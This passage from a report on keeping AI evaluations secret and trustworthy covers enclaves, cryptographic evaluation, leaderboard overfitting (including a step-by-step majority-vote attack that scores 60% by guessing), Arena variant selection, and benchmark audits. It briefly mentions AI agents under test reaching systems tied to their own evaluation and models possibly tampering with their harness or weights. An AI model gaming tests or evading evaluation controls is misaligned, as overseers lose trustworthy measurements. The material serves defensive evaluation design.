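OpenMined had tried the idea two years earlier with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal with no secret data. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud, on an AMD processor and an H100. The researcher who wrote the test code could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

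With everybody on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing, reviewing and approving the test. The 2026 paper likewise names legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, though it doesn't say how long they took.

Participants in 2024 also complained that the system showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people read the certificates. A padlock would save time, but users would have to trust whoever decides when it appears.

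### TRUCE and what the alternatives cost in computing time

Rajore and colleagues built a platform, TRUCE, that supports all four arrangements and a fifth that needs no trusted hardware. In the fifth, the developer and evaluator each keep their own data, and their computers exchange encrypted messages to calculate the model's answers together. Neither side learns anything except the result unless someone breaks the cryptography. However, both sides must know the model's architecture, and the fastest versions assume that both follow the protocol.

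The team timed three of the arrangements on public models and datasets, averaging over ten samples. The table gives seconds per sample.

| Model | Third party | Enclave | Slowdown from the enclave | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base (language) | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 18% | 1.322 |
| Airavata (language) | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 1.6% | 12.157 |
| Llama 2-7B (language) | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 1.1% | 12.269 |
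| VGG16 (images) | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 5% | 0.329 |

NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% is therefore about right for the larger language models and too low for the smallest. All of these models are tiny by current standards, and none ran on more than one graphics processor in the enclave.

Cryptography is far slower than an enclave. At these speeds, the full test of Llama 2-7B, with 5,153 samples, would take under 5 minutes in an enclave and about 17.5 hours with cryptography. The cryptographic method would also require the two computers to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes, compared with 26 to load the enclave. Seventeen hours is tolerable for a short, important test, but a test in which an agent takes thousands of steps would need a much faster method.

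TRUCE also addresses developers' worry that a secret test could be full of mistakes. An auditor picks 100 items at random, and the evaluator shows the auditor only those. If fewer than 95% of all the items are sound, the chance that all 100 are sound is at most about 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%. A dishonest evaluator might show the auditor a good test and then run a bad one. An enclave can rule this out by checking the test it receives against the evaluator's commitment. The audit still exposes 100 items to one more person.

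### What can still go wrong in an enclave

Enclaves reduce the number of organisations the evaluator has to trust, but the evaluator must always trust the chip maker. If the secrets in a chip leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys behind its certificates, an attacker could fake an attestation. The lowest layers of software on the chip are also closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same on every machine of that type, so a cloud provider can't alter them to spy on one customer. The 2024 report mentions several kinds of flaws that enclaves have had, including side channels, which let an attacker infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes. It also warns that clusters would create more of these clues, because the processors have to communicate with each other.

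In the Gemini pilot, the evaluators also had to trust Google as the model's developer, the cloud's owner and the operator of the services that signed and verified the attestation report. The operating system's source code is open, but nobody can rebuild exactly the same file from it, because the build includes Google's private signing keys. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a version Google had published, but could not confirm what was in that version by compiling the source. An enclave in another company's cloud, with a separate verification service, would have provided stronger evidence with the same slowdown.

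Even a perfect measurement shows only which software is running, not whether it has faults, and a fault in any layer, from the firmware to the test program, could expose the prompts. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would also catch a model that tampered with its own harness or weights, because the hash would no longer match. This seems too optimistic, since the enclave measures each layer only as it loads. They warn that an administrator with remote access could change code after the enclave had issued its signed hash, and a model that found a way in could presumably do the same.

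The rule on hidden code was also only partly in force. To follow it fully, Google's engineers would have had to rewrite much of the model's code with functions from open-source libraries, which they judged too much work for the pilot. As a result, some of the code could not be inspected and was not restricted to the agreed list. The team told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement. AVERI relied on Google's word about that code and on whatever limits the surrounding software imposed on it.

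The software measurements also do not prove that the developer uploaded the model its customers use. A developer could submit a more cautious version for a safety test. The evaluator can make this harder by having the enclave publish a hash of the weights and by comparing the uploaded model's answers to some ordinary questions with those of the public service, allowing for random variation.

Outputs from the enclave can also reveal the test. Models often restate a question before answering it, so a developer who received the full responses could reconstruct many of the prompts. The two sides therefore have to agree before the run on exactly what the enclave may release, in what form and to whom. The agreement should cover error messages and activity logs as well as results.

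An enclave also can't undo earlier exposure. MLCommons required the companies that supplied its prompts to keep them secret and didn't share the prompts widely even within its own working groups, but the people who wrote and handled them had still seen them. Exposure can also happen without a leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know the preprint existed.

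### Interactive worlds, tools and network access

Both Gemini pilots sent prompts to a model and collected its answers. A test world has to respond to what the system does, so the evaluator must decide where to run it. The safest place is inside the enclave, next to the system, because the observations and actions then never leave the enclave. But the developer has to approve the world's code without learning the rules. The evaluator can hide the rules in the blacked-out parts of the code if those parts use only functions from a permitted list. That would be much harder for a world built with a large game engine than for a grid puzzle.

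If the world runs on the evaluator's own computers instead, it has to exchange messages with the enclave at every step. This keeps the rules on the evaluator's computers, but it also creates a permanent channel out of the enclave, which the evaluator could use to smuggle out the developer's weights. Both sides can limit the channel to the permitted actions and observations. If each action is a choice of one key out of eight, for example, it carries at most three bits, so 10,000 actions carry less than 4 kilobytes.

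Performance on long interactive tests also depends on memory. The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 so much kept the model's earlier reasoning between requests, in a form the evaluator could not read. At the low reasoning setting, it also cut the cost of a run from $38,166 with the standard harness to $21,298, according to ARC Prize. An evaluator who refuses such a feature to keep the test secret may therefore spend more to measure a much weaker system. But the stored reasoning may include whatever the model has worked out about the hidden game. In an enclave, it should stay inside and be deleted at shutdown, unless both sides agree to save it.

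In the double-blind procedure, both parties approve all the code before it runs, but an agent with tools writes new code during the test. The parties can approve the tool that runs this code, but not the code itself, so the tool has to enforce any limits on what the code does. A tool like FrontierMath's, which runs short Python programs and returns what they print, can work inside an enclave with no outside connection.

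Letting a model search the web during a test can leak the problems. Epoch allowed it in some FrontierMath runs, on the grounds that the problems weren't public and that mathematicians look things up too. That is reasonable for measuring mathematical ability, but a useful query about a hidden problem usually contains part of the problem, and the search company can read the query. If the developer runs the search tool, it can read parts of the test that were meant to be hidden from it.

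An agent with wider network access can expose the test in more ways, for example by posting a question about it on a forum or saving its notes to an online service. It can do this without bad intent, since asking for help is often a sensible way to solve a problem. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached external systems connected with their own evaluation. An evaluator therefore can't rely on instructions to the agent, and has to block forbidden connections using controls outside the agent's environment.

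For many tests, a copy of selected web pages inside the enclave is a good substitute for the live internet, because the agent can search it freely without any query leaving the enclave. The evaluator has to choose the pages before the test, and the selection may hint at what matters, so the copy should include plenty of irrelevant material. Some tasks, such as getting an app through Apple's review, require live access. An evaluator who allows it should log every connection, treat the test environment as exposed from the first run, and use a different one for the next developer.

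## Limiting what scores and repeated attempts reveal

An enclave can hide a test's contents from the developer, but the developer usually still learns the score, which carries information about the test. Suppose a developer tests a system, changes it, tests it again on the same worlds and keeps the change if the score rises. After a hundred rounds, some of the changes will have made the system better, while others will only have raised the score on those particular worlds. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without anyone seeing the test's contents or intending to cheat.

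### How luck grows with the number of attempts

Any score on a limited number of items is partly luck. A system that would solve half of all possible worlds may solve 520 of the 1,000 it is tested on. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied how much luck can distort the leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, where teams submit entries repeatedly. The distortion depends on whether a team chooses all its entries in advance or uses earlier scores to choose later ones.

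If a developer fixes k systems before seeing any score, and the test has n randomly drawn items, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most

2k · e<sup>−2ε²n</sup>

Setting this chance to 5% gives ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n), so the possible error grows very slowly with the number of attempts k, like √(log k / n). On 1,000 items, the error is at most 4.3 percentage points for one attempt, 6.4 for 100 attempts and 8.0 for 10,000.

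The bound fails if the developer chooses later systems after seeing earlier scores, because those systems then depend on the test items. In that case, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n), so 100 times as many attempts can make the error ten times as large.

### Scoring 60% by guessing

Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack anyone could carry out. A slightly stronger version works as follows on a test of 1,000 yes/no questions.

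1. The developer fills in 100 answer sheets at random, submits them and notes the scores.
2. If a sheet scores below half, the developer flips every answer on it, which turns a score of 49% into 51%.
3. For each question, the developer takes the majority answer of the 100 sheets and submits the result as a new sheet.

The score of a random sheet has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 points here. After flipping, the average sheet scores about 1.3 points above half. The vote combines these small advantages into a total gain of about √(k/n)/π. With k = 100 and n = 1,000, that is 0.316/3.14, or 10 points. The final sheet therefore scores about 60%, although the developer knows nothing about the questions.

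The table compares this with simply keeping the best of the random sheets, which the developer could have fixed in advance.

| Random sheets submitted | Expected score of the best sheet | Expected score of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |

(The formula is accurate only while k is much smaller than n. For 1,000 sheets it would give 82%.)

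A developer who sees exact scores can do even better by changing one answer at a time. If the score rises by 0.1 points, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. After 1,001 attempts the developer knows every answer.

Blum and Hardt simulated their attack on a test with 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which counted towards the public leaderboard. They discarded the sheets that scored below half instead of flipping them, which wasted some information. The combined sheet still did far better than chance on the 4,000 public answers, but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

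The attack fails if the evaluator draws new worlds for every attempt. Each sheet is then scored against a different set of correct answers, so a sheet that did well on one set is no more likely than any other to be right on the next. The same applies if a developer submits stored lists of actions instead of answers. A system can still improve between attempts, but only by learning something that also holds in the new worlds.

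### Choosing the luckiest of 27 variants

Drawing new worlds doesn't remove the advantage of publishing only the best of many scores. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a system, each able to solve 50% of all possible worlds, and tests each on 100 worlds. Each score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to announce a score of about 60%.

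A competitor with a better system, one that would solve 55% of all worlds, may submit it only once. The best score among the 27 variants will then be higher than that system's score about four times in five.

This assumes that the variants' errors are independent. If they all take the test in the same 100 worlds, an easy set will help all of them, and the best will stand out less. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the expected advantage falls from 10 points to 5. Using 10,000 worlds would also reduce the advantage, from 10 points to 1 if the errors are independent.

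The figure of 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see the answers of two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to rate each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images. Developers could withdraw variants without publishing their ratings.

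Singh and colleagues also tested the effect by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, the organisation behind the site, replied that the ratings of the identical copies agree within their margins of error. They do, but a developer who may choose between the copies can still publish the one that scored higher by chance. Estimates of this advantage differ. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of 20 variants gained about 50 points according to their main text, but their summary gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants. Arena's simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6% of votes, and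 a lead of 100 means 64%.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as bias. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulation in Singh and colleagues' paper mixes variants that really are better, which a benchmark is meant to find, with variants that are only lucky. The note puts the bias from luck at a constant times √(log M / n) for M variants and n votes, so it grows slowly with the number of variants, as it does when attempts are fixed in advance. Arena also criticises Singh and colleagues for choosing the spread between variants arbitrarily. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

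Arena's strongest point is that people keep voting after a model's release, and new votes gradually correct a lucky start. An evaluator can copy this by retesting the chosen variant on new worlds and publishing only the second score. The lucky variant that scored 60% would then be expected to score 50%. Arena has moved in this direction. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 still allows several private variants, but marks a model's rating as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release. Since April 2026, Arena has also required developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release.

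Retesting doesn't limit what developers learn from the prompts. When Singh and colleagues ran three variants instead of one, the share of the site's prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on data that was 70% from the site. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Even so, a developer who enters many variants sees more of the test and gets more chances at a lucky score.

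### The reusable holdout

Developers want frequent feedback, and two methods let an evaluator give it without revealing much about the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes the reusable holdout, a sealed set of test items that developers can query only through a program called Thresholdout.

1. The evaluator draws two sets of items in the same way, gives the developer one for practice and seals the other. The evaluator also fixes a threshold, a level of random noise and a budget.
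2. The developer submits a system, and the program scores it on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, which the program blurs with a little noise, the program returns the practice score.
4. If they differ by more, it returns the sealed score with some noise added and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 3 points. If a system scores 70% in practice and 69% on the sealed items, the program returns the practice score of 70%, so the developer learns only that this score is roughly right. If the next version scores 80% in practice and 71% on the sealed items, the program might return 71.6%. The developer then knows that most of the improvement did not carry over to the sealed items, and has used up one unit of the budget.

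The limit applies only to misleading practice scores, so a developer who rarely overfits can ask many questions. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of misleading scores the method can handle grows with the square of the number of sealed items. For 1,000 items, that suggests up to a million, but this growth rate leaves out constants that can make the usable number much smaller.

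The method suits tests of new instances within a familiar family. It doesn't suit a test whose rules deliberately differ from those in the practice worlds, because the practice and sealed scores would differ for almost every system. The program would keep returning sealed scores and soon use up its budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, needs no practice set. It displays a new score only if the developer has clearly improved.

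1. The evaluator fixes a step size, for example 2 points.
2. The developer submits a system, and the program scores it on the sealed items.
3. If the score beats the displayed best by more than the step size, the program displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise it displays the old best score again.

Suppose the displayed best score is 62%. A developer whose system scores 55% or 63.4% is shown 62%, while one whose system scores 64.9% is shown 64%. A developer who submits random answer sheets learns almost nothing, because after the first few, hardly any will beat the displayed best by enough to change it.

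The proof relies on a limit to how often the display can change. With a step of 2 points, it can rise at most about 50 times, however many attempts the developer makes. The developer's next choice can depend only on what the display has shown so far. Blum and Hardt therefore count the possible sequences of displayed scores, list every system the developer might submit in response, and apply the bound for attempts fixed in advance to the whole list. The resulting error grows at most like (log(kn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n).

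This guarantee is weak for a test of realistic size. With 100 attempts on 1,000 items, the formula guarantees only that the displayed score is within about 33 points of the truth, even with the best choice of step. By comparison, the majority vote gains just 10 points when the evaluator reveals every score. The Ladder did much better in Blum and Hardt's simulation than the guarantee requires, but the simulation tested only one kind of attack.

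It can be hard to choose the step in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. A new system must beat the old one by more than the standard error of the difference between them. This margin is about 1 percentage point if the two systems get different results on 100 of 1,000 items, and about 2 if they differ on 400. Blum and Hardt tried this version on 1,785 real entries from 200 teams in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The ranking hardly changed, so honest competitors would have lost little.

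A developer can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts and pooling the feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that extra accounts give no advantage.

The Ladder also protects developers from accidental overfitting. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) notes that less careful participants can fall into this if organisers reveal every score. The drawback is that developers never learn about small improvements, even real ones.

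### Simpler limits

Most evaluators can manage without either method, especially if they can generate new worlds cheaply.

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | Any adjustment to the scores | A developer may enter variants under several names |
| Coarse scores | Working out single answers from tiny changes in the score | Scores near a boundary between two grades still reveal a lot |
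| Delayed scores | Adjustment within a round | A developer can use one round's scores in the next if the worlds are the same |
| Fresh worlds each round | Building up knowledge of particular worlds | A developer can still publish only the luckiest score, or tune a system to the family of worlds |

Allowing a single attempt is the most thorough limit. Cruz and Aji argue that requiring one frozen entry turns the "best of many tries" into a single test of general preparation. The evaluator needs to count attempts by organisation instead of by account, and to include private variants. A single attempt can be unlucky, but using more worlds can reduce the role of luck without revealing anything to the developer before the test is over.

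Rounding scores gives a test only limited protection. The majority-vote attack depends only on whether each sheet scored above or below half, so an evaluator who announced just "pass" or "fail" with a pass mark of 50% would reveal enough for it to work. If the evaluator instead rounded to the nearest 10 points, almost every random sheet on 1,000 questions would score "50%" and the attack would fail. But if a developer's system scored close to 55%, the boundary between rounding down to 50% and up to 60%, small changes to the system could still show up in the rounded score. Blum and Hardt show that rounding to 1/√n or finer, which is 3.2 points for 1,000 items, doesn't stop the attack. At the time, Kaggle rounded to 0.001 points.

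Delaying scores works if the developer gets them only after the last attempt, because no attempt can then be based on an earlier score. It does little if later rounds reuse the same worlds. A developer could submit 100 random answer sheets in one round, wait a month for the scores, and submit the majority vote of the higher-scoring ones in the next.

The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the worlds between rounds. If r rounds share n worlds equally, each round gets n/r worlds, and the error grows like √(r log k / n). With 1,000 worlds and 100 attempts in a single round, the error was at most 6.4 points. With four rounds of 25 attempts and 250 worlds each, it is at most about 13. This larger error is a serious drawback for a library of hand-built worlds. A generator avoids it by making 1,000 new worlds for every round. SAIL-ON's evaluators also used unrevealed novelties in each new evaluation.

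### Little overfitting on Kaggle

The formulas describe the worst case, and real competitors seem to have overfitted much less. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared scores across many Kaggle competitions in which teams had repeatedly tested their models on the same public test set. According to the summary in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in the photo-rating contest, where the best entries even did slightly worse on the public part of the test than on the hidden part.

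Several things may explain this. Kaggle limits how often teams may submit and decides the final ranking on hidden data, so a team gains little from inflating its public score. Blum and Hardt also suggest that many competitors keep a new version only if it scores well above their previous best, in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Finally, the attack is easiest on yes/no questions, since theory suggests that overfitting through repeated testing is harder when each question has many possible answers.

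*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* studied a related danger. Developers who adjust a learning program's settings to raise its score on a validation set can end up with settings that do worse on new data than ones they had already tried. This happened in about 40% of the runs.

These results are reassuring for tests with thousands of items, a limit on submissions and a hidden final set. Chance affects scores much more on a test with 100 worlds, and developers can exploit that. The developers of leading AI models also have more at stake than most Kaggle teams, and they can automate the search for changes that raise a score. So the Kaggle results may not hold for a small, important test.

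### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If hiding a test keeps developers from fitting their systems to it, private benchmarks might stay useful for longer than public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 60 benchmarks for language models. The paper calls a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish between the best models and their scores are close to the highest that seems achievable.

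Their measure compares the gap between the first and fifth model, Δ, with the gap's standard error, SE:

S = e<sup>−(Δ/SE)²</sup>

S is close to 1 if the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and close to 0 if it is clearly real. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and concluded that hiding test data doesn't appear to prevent it.

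The evidence for that conclusion is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study therefore can't rule out a large benefit or a large disadvantage from secrecy.

The measure also depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test of n items had only √n. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, then counts as having about 22. The top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% on it, which gives S = 0.92, or very high saturation. With all 500 problems in the formula, S would be 0.14, which they would class as low. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the order stayed much the same, but only 18% remained in the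 same class.

A benchmark's age and number of items were the best predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the saturation formula, since a test with more items has a smaller standard error. Of benchmarks under two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Akhtar and colleagues think that developers gradually optimise for any fixed target, whether or not they can read it. That fits the theory of adaptive overfitting, but they acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause.

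Saturation doesn't prove leakage either. The best models may all have mastered the task, mistakes in the answer key may cap every model's score at the same level, or the test may have too few items to separate the models. On LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to limit contamination, the top five models scored within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%, giving S = 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, because the models score about the same but are still far from perfect.

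A leak can even make a benchmark look less saturated. If one company obtained the answers and its model scored 15 points above the others, the gap between first and fifth place would widen and S would fall.

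## Opening the record for inspection

Once the last system has finished the test, the evaluator can reveal the test environment and open the record to developers and outsiders. How much they can check depends on what data the evaluator has kept.

### What the record has to contain

| Part of the record | What an inspector can do with it |
|---|---|
| The test world, its seed, and the exact versions of the generator and the software it uses | Rebuild the world and confirm that the evaluator didn't alter it |
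| The instructions and observations exactly as the system received them | Find out whether the system had enough information to succeed |
| The scoring code | Recompute the score and look for faults in the rule |
| The system's version, harness, settings and budget | Tell which system earned the score |
| Every action, in order | Replay the run and find the step where it went wrong |
| Crashes, timeouts, retries and discarded runs | Check that the evaluator treated all systems alike |
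| Every human intervention, with the reason for it | Separate what the system did from what people did for it |

The record needs the system's exact input because the harness often changes a task before passing it to the system. A position paper, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), proposes a standard format that stores the original task separately from the text the model received. If a harness cuts off the last line of every long task, an inspector who reads only the original tasks will conclude that the system ignored instructions it never received.

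Settings can change a score a great deal. A contributor to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a discussion on LessWrong, noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for its model o3-mini, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The contributor, who apparently worked for Epoch AI, reported that their own test gave 11%. They didn't know what had produced the higher score, but suggested extra computing power, tools or a majority vote over many answers. A published record of the settings would have shown the cause.

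Evaluators should also list the tasks they left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch excludes 16 of the programming benchmark's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A system that solves 350 of 477 tasks scores 73%, but it would score 70% if the other 23 counted as failures.

Cruz and Aji want the organisers of their proposed Olympiad to publish a short manifest for each entry, listing the entry's version, settings, budget, failures and any exclusions. In their example, an entry ran out of time on 3 of 1,200 items.

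Storage space is rarely a good reason to keep less than the full record. One screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game takes about 2 kilobytes, so the screens from 10,000 moves take about 20 megabytes.

### An inspection step by step

1. The inspector hashes the released material and compares the result with the commitment the evaluator published before the test.
2. The inspector runs the generator with the released seed and compares the world it produces with the one in the record.
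3. The inspector feeds the recorded actions into the rebuilt world one at a time and checks that each produces the recorded observation. If the observations match for 411 steps and differ at the 412th, the inspector knows where to look.
4. The inspector recomputes the score with the released scoring code.
5. The inspector reads the disputed cases and any with odd results, such as a task that every system failed.
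6. If the inspector finds a fault, the evaluator publishes it, corrects it and applies the correction to every system.

Step 4 can't show that the scoring rule was sensible, because the same code will produce the same errors. For example, the iPhone app with the invented phone number would still count as a success.

The correction in step 6 can change the ranking. Suppose system A initially scores 150 out of 200 and system B scores 148, but the scoring code rejected correct answers on ten tasks. If A had answered three of those ten correctly and B eight, their corrected scores are 153 and 156, which puts B ahead.

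The evaluator can make this correction from the saved answers. But a fault in the world itself, such as a door that failed to open, changes how the systems act, so the evaluator has to run them all again. By then, developers may have read the record, so the evaluator should keep the frozen copies until the deadline for appeals has passed and use those for the rerun.

This is harder with a remote service, because the evaluator has no frozen copy and the developer could adjust the service after reading the record. An independent person should inspect the record before developers see it, so that any rerun happens while the test environment is still secret. Cruz and Aji's timetable allows time for this, since they would publish the scores first and the tasks and code two to four weeks later. They also want a simple appeals process, because they expect most disputes to come from unusual cases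 in the scoring or the harness.

### When an exact replay is impossible

An inspector needs only the test environment and the recorded actions to replay a run, even if the AI system is private or behaves randomly. A successful replay shows that the recorded actions earned the reported score, but somebody has to rerun the system to find out whether it would do as well again.

A replay can fail if the evaluator didn't record chance events in the world. The seed may fix a world's layout while its weather or other characters depend on random numbers drawn during the run. The evaluator can prevent this by saving those numbers too. A world that depends on live services can't be replayed at all. For example, Apple's reviewers won't consider the same app again under the same conditions. In such cases, an inspector has only the logs and must trust whoever kept them.

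Rerunning a language model seldom gives identical results, because most models generate text partly at random. Cruz and Aji propose that organisers either switch off this randomness or decide in advance how many runs to do and how to combine the results.

An inspector also has to know how large a difference to expect between runs. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks in the test and 52 in a rerun. If chance played as large a part as possible in every task, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 percentage points, so a drop of 8 would be unremarkable. But if the system always solves the same tasks, even a small drop suggests that something has changed. The inspector can estimate the expected difference by running the same version several times, but not after the developer has withdrawn the model.

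If the detailed logs of a private service can't be published, Cruz and Aji would accept summary data on running times, errors and timeouts. This data could show, for example, that a service had failed on a third of the tasks, but a developer couldn't use it to diagnose a wrong answer.

### What audits have found in existing benchmarks

Inspections of well-known benchmarks have found far more faults than their makers expected.

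| Benchmark | Who audited it | How they chose items for close review | Items judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, which runs it | AI-assisted review of the benchmark, then human review | 147 of 350 (42%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, which published it | 138 of 500 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently | At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI | 286 of 731 public tasks that an automatic filter flagged | 200 according to AI agents and a researcher, 249 according to engineers |

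In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the mathematics problems, and that a human review would follow. In June, Epoch AI released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that every model scored higher on the new version, while the ranking stayed similar. The faulty problems had therefore made the models look weaker than they were.

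Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release. Epoch AI had also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 5% of problems. The gap between 5% and 42% is too large to be due to chance, unless the sample was tiny. The later reviewers probably applied a stricter standard or noticed errors that the earlier ones had missed.

SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from bug reports in open-source programs. A system has to change the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company ran o3 on each problem 64 times and picked the 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every fault they reported.

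In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't include. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three, so models that repaired only the described bug failed. Another 5.1% had other faults.

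The 59.4% figure covers only problems that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, and faulty problems are likely to be more common among those than in the whole benchmark. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems are faulty, and a model fails 90% of the faulty problems and 20% of the sound ones. It fails 45 faulty and 190 sound problems, so 19% of its failures involve a faulty problem, although only 5% of all problems are faulty.

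The audit does establish that about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If the 82 can't be solved as written, no system should score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would leave developers competing for about 3 more points.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they looked at the automatic analysis.

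The percentages are of all 731 tasks, but only the 286 flagged tasks got the closer review, so the audit missed any fault the filter missed. It may also have overcounted faults. OpenAI doesn't report mixing unflagged tasks into the engineers' work, a check that would have shown how often they call an ordinary task broken.

Some of the faults in SWE-bench Pro raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The agents found this in 4.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, a larger share than either group found to be sound, so it must have passed some broken ones.

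OpenAI has an interest in these results because its own models are evaluated on both tests, and faults in a test can excuse a model's failures. But the problems in SWE-bench Verified and the audited part of SWE-bench Pro are public, so anyone can check OpenAI's examples. Outsiders can't check most of Epoch AI's corrections, because it has published only twelve of the FrontierMath problems.

These three audits show that careful review before a test isn't enough. Three experts had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release in August 2024, but OpenAI published the faults 18 months later. Evaluators should therefore keep their records for years and be prepared to correct old results. The audits don't give a fault rate for benchmarks in general, since all three examined difficult tests in mathematics or programming, probably because the auditors already suspected faults.

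Correcting a benchmark can change how models rank, although it didn't for FrontierMath. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected one.

### Finding suspicious items in the results

An inspector can find some faulty items without solving them by comparing different systems' scores. Item discrimination is the correlation between systems' scores on one item and their total scores on all the others. The correlation is high when strong systems usually solve the item and weak ones don't. It is negative when weak systems solve the item more often than strong ones, which may mean the answer key is wrong.

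*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* calculates this for 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using the results of 66 models. One question had a correlation of 0.84, while others were near zero or negative. A negative value is a reason to check the question, but it doesn't prove the question is faulty. The method also needs many more systems than a test with five entrants would provide. Even 66 models may provide fewer than 66 independent results, because many share training data or descend from the same model.

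The same paper describes a fault that nobody would find by checking items one by one. The bAbI test includes simple deductions, such as working out that Emily is afraid of mice because she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models solved them, the groups closely matched the answers, with nearly all the "wolf" answers in one group and nearly all the "sheep" answers in another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, even though every question was a valid deduction.

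### Four positions on how much to open

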